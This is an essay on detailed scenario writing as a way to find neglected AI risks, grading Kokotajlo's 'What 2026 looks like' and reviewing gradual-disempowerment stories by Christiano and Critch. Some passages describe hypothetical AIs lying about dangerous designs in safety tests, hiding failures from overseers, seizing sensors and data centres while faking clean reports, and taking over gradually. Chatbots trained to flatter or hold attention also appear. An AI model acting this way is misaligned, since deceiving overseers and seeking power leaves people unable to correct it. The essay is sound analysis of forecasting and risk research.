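# Detailed scenario writing as a way of finding neglected AI risks

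## What a detailed scenario is and how to judge it

A detailed scenario is a concrete, dated story of how the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could unfold, specific enough that readers can argue with it now and grade it later. The model for the genre is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he wrote while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He and four co-authors later published a much longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). One of several reasons people give for writing scenarios is that the work turns up neglected risks, which are dangers that get little research, money or policy attention relative to their likely importance. It is hard to tell whether it does, because a story can be widely read, or even come true, without having turned up anything new.

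Three ideas recur in these stories. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. It is a concern because developers train modern systems on examples instead of programming their behaviour line by line. A company can write down the goals it wants but, as Kokotajlo and colleagues stress, have no way to check whether the training instilled them. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over society against human wishes. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. If a company's systems let it make a week and a half's worth of progress in a week, it gets better systems sooner, and those speed up the next round of research.

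### Forecasts, scenario sets, games and fiction

Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* traces scenario planning to the years after the Second World War and to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn described a scenario as a fairly detailed description of an imagined chain of events leading to some situation, such as a war. An analyst could use it to get a feeling for the points where someone's choice would change the course of events. Kahn insisted that a scenario was not a predictive device, whereas the stated aim of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy.

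That aim brings the detailed scenario close to a probability forecast, which attaches a number to a question that will later have an answer, such as a 30% chance that a certain law passes by 2030. A forecast is much better at expressing confidence, because a story has to follow one path. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, concedes that nobody can gracefully write a plot in which the United States nationalises advanced AI "with 38% probability", so readers cannot tell from the plot alone which parts the writers would bet on. But somebody must think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer. AI forecasters also lack a base rate, because there have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours planning with several futures, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in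 which the pooled predictions of the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance.

A scenario set is several contrasting futures that planners build from a few key uncertainties, usually without claiming that any one is the most likely. Shell made the approach famous in business. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the UK's Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023. The team picked five very important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Narratives were written only after that vote. The 2026 update uses six uncertainties, again has five futures, and gives no likelihoods.

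The builder of a scenario set first fixes the end state as a combination of settings and then writes a story to fit it, whereas the writer of a detailed scenario doesn't know the end state until the story gets there. Sets cover more possibilities, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes one academic project in which the possible values of 14 uncertainties combined into more than 15 million futures, which the researchers used a computer to reduce to four.

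In a tabletop exercise, people role-play governments, companies or AI systems with a facilitator as a scenario unfolds, and no one person controls the plot. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise because every player pursues the interests of an assigned role, which an author working alone can easily forget to do for all her characters at once.

Kokotajlo observes that most fiction authors start with some idea of how the story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. In practice, the difference between a scenario and this kind of fiction is less obvious than it sounds. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he recalls that participants at the workshop for which he began his 2021 story all heard the same instructions, but some wrote timelines with dates while others wrote a day in the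 life of a character in 2035.

Writers may also choose a scenario's ending for reasons that are not literary. Futures researchers have long distinguished between asking what will happen, what can happen and how to reach a given target, as *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) does. Those who ask the third question usually work backwards from the target. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario of this third kind. It is as specific about dates and events as its predecessor, *AI 2027*, but the group chose the outcome first: a delay of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027* is itself partly of this kind. It reports that the main story was written with no particular ending in mind, and that a second branch was then added to show a more hopeful one. A danger in the main story and a remedy in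 the hopeful branch are therefore not quite equal as evidence about the method.

### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo's procedure is to write a history of the first year, then write the second year taking the first as given, then the third taking both as given, and so on until the story reaches some conclusion. At every step, the writer asks what would really happen in that situation.

Treating earlier entries as given forces the author to follow through on their consequences. Suppose that in year one, companies sell AI agents that make purchases on a customer's behalf. The author can't drop these agents in year two. If they work well, somebody will try to trick them into buying worthless goods, shops will redesign their websites for them, and a regulator will get complaints. In year three the author has to account for all of these developments, whereas an essayist writing about "AI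 and commerce" could pick whichever one suited the argument.

Kokotajlo openly says that his 2021 story is rough. He had to invent a lot to make it as detailed as he wanted, and several times he kept an event he thought implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on. In Sun's interview, he estimates that the story took him about two months at half-time. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. They wrote it period by period to the end, then scrapped it and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

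Scenarios can also be written with less effort. In Lifland and Griffin's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), participants wrote a story in five stages, running from the present to artificial superintelligence, and then swapped drafts in groups of three. Readers considered how their own forecasts would change if they saw events follow a draft up to a given stage. This is a good way to find the stage at which two people start to disagree. Nearly all of the 23 people who returned the feedback form thought the time well spent, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. The feedback is evidence that people like the exercise, but it doesn't show whether they found a danger they hadn't known about.

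### How a story could expose a missing problem

There are three ways in which it might happen, and the authors offer an example of each.

A gap in the plot is the plainest way a scenario can reveal a neglected problem. While drafting its next scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than the best humans. The writers then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they report that this also changed their real policy priorities. This is a good example but a limited one, because the need to verify treaties is one of the oldest lessons of arms control. The writers gained a sense of timing and urgency about something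 already known.

Writing a story may also show the author that a possibility they had dismissed is coherent after all. Kokotajlo's abandoned sequel to his 2021 story is a partial example. He had put advanced AI at around 2029, but by the time he had written to the end of 2026, an AI takeover seemed about to happen, as he later explained in a note beneath the post. In the unfinished draft, it comes in 2027. He had not dismissed takeover beforehand, so the writing mainly changed the date. Writing can also show that a possibility is less plausible than it seemed. Kahn thought even unrealistic scenarios helped discussion, if only because people could then see what was unrealistic about them.

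Finally, an author who has to move every actor each year has to ask what each of them wants. The AI Futures Project tests a scenario by asking whether its world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, given what everyone else is doing. If it isn't, the plot depends on someone holding back for no stated reason. Kokotajlo told Sun that this kind of thinking, in an unpublished scenario from his time at OpenAI, first showed him that once one company pulls ahead in an intelligence explosion, its trailing rivals gain a reason to call for safety rules. His favourite example came from a tabletop exercise in which a player suggested having very capable AIs build a lie detector that works. Leaders could then test one another's cabinets daily for treaty violations, and a president could test his own officials for loyalty, which in that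 game led to a coup and a countercoup.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected to the equilibrium test, arguing that governments often act on ego or whim and that a planner who assumes rational states will be wrong about the ones that matter. The group allows for this, but asks the scenario's author to explain why an actor would pass up an advantage. That seems fair, though the test then depends on how well the author understands politics.

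All of these examples rely on the writers' memories of where an idea came from, which are poor evidence. In the interview with Sun, Kokotajlo at first places his 2021 story and the workshop that produced it two years apart, then corrects himself and calls his memory rusty. There is no reason to doubt his good faith, but he could also misremember whether he had an idea before he started writing.

### The rival account

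Authors, then, may simply put in the dangers they already fear. Sun opens her interview by citing critics who hold that scenarios and expert surveys are always framed to advance the goals of the people who frame them. On this view, authors choose the dangers at the start, and the year-by-year procedure only makes them seem to emerge from the story.

Kahn faced a version of the charge in the Cold War, when critics said that only a paranoid personality could dream up the plots in military scenarios. He replied that such events happen in the real world and that a planner's job is to worry about how things can go wrong. This is a decent defence of writing about unpleasant things, but it does not answer the point about novelty. Kahn partly conceded that point elsewhere in the same text, when he allowed that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on.

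The rival account has some support in the AI case too. In the introduction to his 2021 post, Kokotajlo says that he means to keep writing until the story reaches "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." So extinction was on the list of endings from the beginning. But the list included none of the steps in between, and a person can already fear an outcome without knowing which institution will fail first, or in what year. One can test the two accounts by looking for a scenario's specific mechanisms in earlier writing by the same author or circle. The mechanisms should all appear there if the rival account is entirely right, but at least some should be missing if the defenders are right.

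### Why an unlikely story can still be useful

Adding detail to a scenario lowers the probability that all of it will happen. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a reader who finds every step likely should still consider the complete story unlikely. At 90% per step, the probability is about 35%, and with twenty steps at 80%, it is about 1%. *AI 2027* makes far more than twenty claims, and Kokotajlo grants that the probability of that exact story is "extremely small".

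Two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. The Alignment Forum's entry *Burdensome Details* explains that added detail therefore makes a story less probable, even though it tends to make the story sound more plausible. Psychologists have studied this error in experiments. Writers are as prone to this error as readers. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario in detail can make it feel more likely than scenarios nobody wrote, and it calls anchoring on a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the exercise.

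None of this makes the story useless for finding problems, because the probability of a problem is not the probability of the story in which somebody noticed it. Suppose a danger comes up at step three of the ten. It needs only the first three steps, and 0.8^3 is about 51%. It may not need even those, since the same danger might arise in futures that look quite different. In general:

P(problem) = P(story) × P(problem if the story happens) + P(no story) × P(problem if it does not)

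Suppose the 
story has a probability of 0.107, the problem is certain to occur if the story happens, and it also occurs in 30% of all other futures. The problem's total probability is then 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.3, or about 37%. Most of that, about 27 percentage points, comes from futures that nobody wrote down.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the 30% figure, and the scenario supplies no evidence for it. Writing a scenario can identify a problem, but judging the problem's priority takes other work, such as forecasting specific questions. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios partly as a way to find which questions to forecast. A policy aimed at the problem should also work in futures where the rest of the scenario doesn't happen.

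### Four questions and four verdicts

To find out whether an exercise exposed a neglected risk, one can put four questions to it.

1. Prior record: had anyone described the problem before, and how prominently?
2. Contribution: what did the scenario add, such as a mechanism, a date, an order of events or an actor nobody had considered?
3. Uptake: did anyone do anything as a result, by way of research, money or policy?
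4. Outcome: did events bear it out?

A scenario can do well by one standard and badly by another. It may change policy but turn out wrong, or be right but go unread. Judging by outcome is also difficult because a warning that works can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. A search for earlier mentions can show that an idea was old but can never quite prove that it was new.

Prior record, contribution and outcome together lead to one of four verdicts: discovered, sharpened, publicised or missed. An invented case shows the differences. In a scenario written in 2030, hospitals hand over the job of ordering medicines to AI agents.

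- *Discovered*: the exercise produced the idea. In year three the author has to describe a network failure, asks who can still place orders by hand, and realises that the hospitals have let all those people go. No earlier publication mentions it.
- *Sharpened*: the exercise made a known idea more precise. Pharmacists already worry that automated ordering could cause shortages. The author works out that most hospitals rent their agents from the same supplier, so that one faulty update would make them all hoard the same antibiotic in the same week.
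- *Publicised*: the exercise spread a known idea. The author takes the shortage warning from a pharmacy journal and adds nothing to it, but a health minister reads the story and orders a reserve stock.
- *Missed*: the exercise failed to contain the problem. The story follows the agents for five years, and the scandal that actually comes is criminals placing orders in the cloned voices of doctors.

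One scenario can receive all four verdicts, each for a different problem. A passing remark that "things could go wrong with AI in hospitals" does not count as a discovery, because nobody could have acted on it. Since no story contains everything, a miss counts against the method mainly when the problem arose in the years and places the author set out to describe, as the cloned voices did.

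## What 2026 Looks Like: risks flagged in 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is a good first case for the four questions because nearly all the dates it covers have now passed and he has publicly reviewed it several times.

The post came out of an online workshop held on 25 and 26 June 2021 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Kokotajlo organised it with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, they thanked John Salvatier for the idea and mentioned a trial day some months earlier. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for participants to write plausible future histories, or "vignettes", and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's. One of his sample objections was that the US government would surely do something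 at that point in the story.

Kokotajlo's post aimed to fill a gap described by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher it quotes. Shlegeris wanted somebody to write down what the world is like in each year up to an intelligence explosion. He said he couldn't write even one consistent and plausible version himself, unless AI progress was ridiculously fast. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists several broader aims, including noticing themes that recur across stories and may deserve wider thought. That aim is close to a search for neglected risks, but it requires comparing many stories, and Kokotajlo's is only one.

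### The forecasts that made its name

Most of the praise for the post concerns Kokotajlo's predictions about AI capabilities. In his story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022, and hype peaks in 2023. Models start writing notes to themselves before they answer, which researchers now call chain of thought. By 2025, developers combine models into what he called bureaucracies, where one model hands part of a task to another and a third reviews the work. Companies now sell these systems as agents. In the story's 2026, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work.

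He went through the story again in an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He says he asked at each stage what the obvious next step was, given existing technology, and he thinks he was lucky with the exact years. He wrongly expected agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Developers instead used mathematics, coding and web research problems.

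The post seemed less novel to insiders than it has to later readers. Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called it surprisingly prescient but asked whether the best-informed people in 2021 would have found it somewhat boring. Kokotajlo replied that it had seemed less wild to them, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it was about right.

The only systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader whom the commenters call Jonny. He listed the claims for 2022 to 2024 and scored each 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if unambiguously right. The printed totals contain an addition error, but the yearly rows add up to 19 right, 9 partial and 7 wrong out of 35. The mean scores below are calculated from those rows.

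| Year | Right | Partial | Wrong | Claims | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Jonny reports a mean of 1.43, which doesn't match his individual scores, though the difference is small compared with the other sources of error. He spent roughly an hour scoring, mostly by intuition, with an occasional quick search. He changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland. Lifland did not check every claim, and he published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo a few weeks later. In an earlier study, Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Jonny calls the comparison somewhat unfair.

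So the grade is good, but it is little evidence of how well the post worked as a way of finding dangers. Jonny had the sense, from skimming, that the technical claims did better than the claims about society. He also stopped grading at 2024, and the most dramatic social claims are in the entry for 2026. His list left out the claim that an early use of opinion-shifting AI would be to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. He found the omission when he had an AI model extract the predictions as a check.

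Someone could predict AI agents in 2025 without noticing any way those agents might do harm, so the dangers in the story need to be considered separately from its predictions about AI capabilities.

### Propaganda and the divided internet

Kokotajlo sounded most alarmed about propaganda. In his scenario for 2024, Russia and other states use language models to produce far more of it for less money. Political campaigns use polling data to train models, which are rewarded for moving readers towards a chosen opinion, not just for getting clicks. Social networks adjust their feeds to make users less likely to break the rules in a post within the next 48 hours. Companies reward their chatbots partly for persuading users to adopt better views.

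In the scenario's 2026, the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one and take on the opinions promoted there, usually without noticing. The same environment has shaped Western politicians, their governments can barely act, and people call it a miracle that the United States isn't in a civil war.

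Little of this was new in 2021. Kokotajlo linked to a report on AI propaganda from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and in the story he calls the effects natural extensions of trends that had run for years or even decades. Since he had also written a post about AI persuasion tools in 2020, the propaganda passages lend some support to the view that scenario authors put in what they already fear.

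"What 2026 Looks Like" also gives a reason why the territories would be few and large. Models that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so small companies rent them from big ones and accept the big companies' politics too. In one example, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system. They have less money and technical talent, so their propaganda runs on older models and is years behind. This prediction is more specific than a general worry about filter bubbles, so it can be checked against what happens.

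The prediction did turn out wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an admiring account of the post, already listed the missing wave of AI propaganda among the post's errors. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo conceded that he had "basically missed this", though he thinks some of it happened on a smaller scale. People did sort themselves politically to some extent. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and rivals such as Truth Social and Bluesky attracted users with particular politics. But this didn't require AI, and many left-wing users stayed on Musk's platform.

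Kokotajlo's best explanation is that technology companies' politics changed. In 2021 many of them leaned openly to the left and applied their moderation rules accordingly, and he assumed that they would keep doing so with better tools. Instead the practice became unfashionable, and some companies switched sides and supported Donald Trump. He may also have overestimated the effect of Russia's online campaign around the 2016 election, which was one of his starting points. In a later comment on the post, he noted research suggesting that it had mattered less than he'd thought.

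He is still not sure how wrong he was. He told Collier that the effect might be negligible, or might be as large as he had feared without anyone realising, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. A reader of the interview argued that the forecast had come true at a deeper level, through flattering chatbots and recommendation systems. Such hidden influence is possible, but it differs from what the story describes, which is large political territories that an outsider can easily see.

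There is little sign that anyone acted on the propaganda passages, though they impressed people. One reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What 2026 looks like* singled out the discussion of propaganda as "an important model". Someone who used the story to set priorities in 2021 could easily have given most weight to propaganda, the part that has held up worst.

### Why persuasive AI need not change a country's mind

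Poor persuasion by AI systems does not explain why the forecast failed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

An experiment of this sort measures how a persuasive system affects people who are already talking to it. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have such a conversation, how long their new views last, and what opposing campaigns do. As a made-up example, suppose a conversation changes the minds of 10% of the people who have it, a campaign gets 2% of voters into such a conversation, and half of those who changed their minds still hold the new view on election day. The campaign has then moved 0.10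 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%, of voters. Doubling the system's persuasiveness raises this only to 0.2%, and an equally good campaign by the other side would roughly cancel the effect.

Chatbot propaganda also requires someone who wants to spread it and can get away with it. Kokotajlo gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which caused a backlash when it started talking about "white genocide". A competent propagandist would give a chatbot only a very slight tilt. But to train for such a tilt, a company has to measure whether users' opinions are changing, and Kokotajlo and Collier agree that this is hard, especially for a company like OpenAI that sees less of its users' data than Google does. Collier adds that people's core political beliefs are difficult to change, and that developers have found it harder than expected to give models a partisan outlook, because the training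 texts pull different companies' models towards similar answers.

None of these obstacles is permanent. In the invented example, a company that already talks to half of all voters could move 2.5% of them without becoming more persuasive, which is enough to decide many elections. The forecast may therefore have been early rather than wrong. If so, the things to watch are how many people an interested party can reach and whether it has a reason to sway them, which experiments on persuasiveness don't measure.

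### The chip conflict

In the story, the United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle" in 2024, with export controls and tariffs. This was a modest extrapolation, since the United States had put tariffs on Chinese chips in 2018 and cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology in 2020. Broad restrictions on AI chips arrived in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so Kokotajlo was right about the direction but expected them later than they came.

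He was less accurate about chip supply. In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build new factories. The actual shortage got worse, particularly for the fast memory that AI chips need, and delays held up the new plants. Jonny counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none seemed able to make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies could build factories.

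The passage gives very little warning, and on chips the post at most publicised a known conflict. In the story, the chip battle barely slows anyone down and leads to no crisis. China's leaders privately bring forward their date for annexing Taiwan, but their reason is that propaganda has gone well in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Kokotajlo never connects this plan to the chip war in the same year, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. An author writing year by year has to keep earlier events in mind, but can still miss how two of them are related.

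### Attachment to chatbots

People were confiding in chatbots long before 2021. Joseph Weizenbaum saw it happen in the 1960s with ELIZA, a very simple program he had written at MIT. Kokotajlo underestimated how widely chatbots were already used in 2021. The day after he published, he learned that China already had 10 million active chatbot users and a market worth $420 million a year, and he added a note to the post. He also underestimated future use. "What 2026 Looks Like" describes hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots, with many treating the chatbots as friends, but he told Collier that the real figure is already in the billions.

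But attachment does almost no harm in the story. It appears in 2024 as a stereotype of a naive man in a basement whose only friend is a chatbot he believes is conscious, and its main effect is to make AI less fashionable. By the time of the interview, Collier could assume readers had heard of "AI psychosis", the popular name for cases in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions.

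Kokotajlo came close to this. In the same entry for 2024, a company trains its chatbot to keep conversations going, the chatbot starts stalling, and the engineers notice and fix the reward. Real chatbots learned to flatter people, which is harder to catch because, as Kokotajlo said of ChatGPT's sycophancy, the problem lies in a general pattern of behaviour over many conversations and not in any particular sentence. He described the lonely user and the chatbot trained to hold his attention on the same page, but didn't consider how the chatbot would affect the user. This counts as a miss, since the harm arose within the years he covered.

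AI-assisted hacking is another miss, although Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, included it in a quick list of predictions in the comments.

### Tests that tempt AIs to misbehave

In the story's 2025, safety researchers set up situations in which an AI could seemingly gain from betraying humans, to see whether it does. Some AIs press a button marked "kill all humans" or lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. The press covers these results excitedly, but few people are shocked, because researchers can also set up situations in which the AIs refuse to press the button, or in which they explain that Islam is true, so anyone can find a test result that supports the view they already hold.

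Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. People who worried about such deception often hoped that a clear warning would settle the argument. Kokotajlo instead described a future in which warnings do come, but are so easy to produce and so varied that they settle nothing. This gave researchers a more specific problem to fix before the first results appeared.

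It also looks like his best forecast about society. Collier says confusing results like this, followed by arguments over what they meant, "certainly happened a lot in 2025", and Thane lists the dismissal of scary demonstrations among the things the post got right. Neither counted cases, so this is only an informed impression.

Kokotajlo later tried the comparison himself. He got ChatGPT most of the way to saying that Islam is true, but it took a lot of coaxing. The coaxing matters more than he suggests, because if an AI needs heavy steering to endorse a religion but lies or sabotages its task in a setting that looks natural, the religious example gives no reason to dismiss the lying or sabotage. A reader of the post asked whether people would succeed as often if they tried equally hard, in equally natural-seeming circumstances. A useful study would report how much steering each result took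 and run a harmless comparison with the same amount of steering.

### What chatbots say about their own feelings

The last part of the story is about what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", a joking reference to Marx. Millions of times a day, people ask chatbots what they feel and want. At first the answers are inconsistent, which embarrasses the companies. When an answer offends some group, its members share screenshots, and the company adjusts the training until the chatbot gives a safer one.

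Kokotajlo thought users would be bored by chatbots that flatly deny having feelings, and many would find the denial hard to believe. He expected companies to drift towards chatbots that talk about pain and pleasure, complain that the system is rigged, and hope for a world where humans and AIs live in harmony. In the scenario, some companies try to forbid such talk, but users get round the ban by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. The usual compromise is to let the chatbot continue after a disclaimer with links to the scientific debate. By the end of 2026, nobody can show whether the chatbots are sincere.

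If commercial pressure and public outrage determine what chatbots say about their feelings, their statements are poor evidence of whether they have any. People could grant moral standing to systems that feel nothing, or ignore the suffering of systems that companies have trained to deny it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had published part of this in 2017. They proposed that anyone testing an AI for consciousness should first keep it away from human writing on the subject, since it could otherwise learn to say the right things. Kokotajlo added an account of how customers, critics and companies would influence the answers in a product with a huge audience.

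In October 2023 he wrote beneath the post that he was "basically reversing" the forecast. He still thought customers wanted less restricted chatbots, but he had overlooked how few companies would control the best models. With so little competition, those companies could all train their AIs to avoid talk of sentience, and most people would accept this to get the better model. He added that he could probably have worked this out in 2021 if he had thought longer. Later, he pointed to Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and to xAI's promotion of Grok as a blunter chatbot, and wondered whether he had been right the first time.

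In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo concluded that his prediction was partly right. Companies began with stock denials, and some later moved away from them. Collier objected that Anthropic and xAI had acted out of conviction rather than in response to customer demand, and that ChatGPT dominates the market too heavily for a chatbot's personality to matter much. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He also said he had not foreseen that users would post strange conversations about AI consciousness and that these posts would enter the training data of later models.

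Although the forecast has wavered, the question has lasted, and Kokotajlo says it came from the writing. In an August 2021 comment, he said he had never considered it before he wrote the story, and in 2026 he told Collier that he thought to ask it only when he reached that part. This is plausible, because an author who has just given chatbots hundreds of millions of users has to decide how the chatbots answer the obvious questions.

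The 2021 comment is much better evidence than the interview. Kokotajlo made it within weeks of writing the post, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone could have praised the passage for foresight. In the 2026 interview, he was answering Collier's question about what writing scenarios is good for, and he had already founded the AI Futures Project. There is also some support from a reader of the post, who wrote that the way chatbots would converge on whatever their customers expected seemed so obvious in retrospect that he couldn't believe he hadn't thought of it.

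Even so, Kokotajlo can only say that the question was new to him, and he can't be sure that nobody else suggested it. He wrote the story around a workshop where people exchanged ideas about the future of AI, and in his acknowledgements he apologised for forgetting the people who had probably influenced him most. Nobody knows when he would have reached the question without the story, either. The field had to think about it in June 2022, ten months after he posted, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

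It seems fair to say that Kokotajlo discovered the problem for himself and made it clearer to everyone else. His lead of ten months could have been useful, since a company might have used the time to decide how its chatbot should talk about feelings. But neither he nor Collier says the post influenced any company's policy.

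## Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. Two researchers published stories about this between 2019 and 2021, and a theoretical paper followed in 2025 that openly acknowledged how much it owed to earlier work. The idea's origins are therefore better documented than those of Kokotajlo's question about chatbots' feelings, which makes it easier to check whether the stories came first.

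### Stories of a slow failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes an AI catastrophe that differs from the usual picture of a powerful, malicious system catching its makers by surprise. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error and so favours goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. If AI systems become very good at lowering the reported figure, they will eventually do it by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. In this scenario, investors will also own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has achieved something.

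In the first half of Christiano's post, people get richer for a while, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Human decisions matter less and less, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". The second half describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano gives no dates and says that none of the post's concerns are novel.

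Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, told a fuller story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful AI systems and none in charge. His story, "The Production Web", begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly and settle some conflicts. Companies that keep human managers take longer to close deals and begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

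The most automated companies then start trading with each other. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robotic factories form a network that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for the network, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

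Meanwhile, goods are cheap and plentiful. This makes it hard to take the companies to court, because a competition case has to show that consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

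Nobody in this story seizes power, and at most steps somebody gets what they wanted. Critch then rewrote the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and the others have to follow. Critch concludes that competition to produce drives the outcome and that it hardly matters who takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one person wanders off or a different person leads.

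Rewriting the story was a good idea, because someone who read only the first version might think that faster banks would save everyone. Rewriting is still a weak test, because the same author decided how every version ended.

A week later Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it some months before, and was reminded to publish it by Critch's post, which he found similar in many ways. In this story people are fairly good at fixing AI's mistakes. When an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, developers start to penalise gains that later turn out to be fraudulent. When a factory colludes with its auditors, people add checks on the auditors. But each repair also trains the systems to prevent any trouble from being reported, and by then the economy is too complicated for people to check without relying on those reports. Eventually machines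 seize the sensors and data centres, and the reports continue to show no problems even though the humans are dead or powerless.

The story describes a takeover after a long buildup, and Christiano said in a comment that every machine in it is misaligned. In the story, people stop listening to the AI watchdogs because a system trained to find alarming stories can always find one, which anticipates a point in Kokotajlo's post four months later.

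Both of Christiano's stories depend on people not reversing course. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave one reason they might not. Once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything, counting the AIs, will oppose taking it back.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, cultures and states look after people as well as they do. Part of the answer is explicit control, which people exert by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The rest is what the paper calls implicit alignment, where institutions serve people because they need people to function. The paper argues that implicit alignment may matter more, and is harder to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

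"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee to illustrate how the economy works. A customer can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas all gain by supplying it, and because she has money, which she probably earned through useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, people lose their wages. Unless somebody replaces that income, they also stop spending, and companies no longer have that spending to guide what they make.

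The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful beliefs have always spread, but a belief that ruined its believers had trouble lasting, because it needed living people to pass it on. AI systems could remove that limit by writing, selecting and spreading material without people. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models will now play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, so it is poor evidence that a culture could last without people.

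| | How people steer it | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, purchases | Workers make the goods and spend their wages on them | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions |
| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation | People create ideas and pass them on | AI systems create, select and spread ideas |
| State | Voting, protest, legal action | People pay taxes, staff the army and apply the law | AI profits fund the state, and AI systems police, fight and draft laws |

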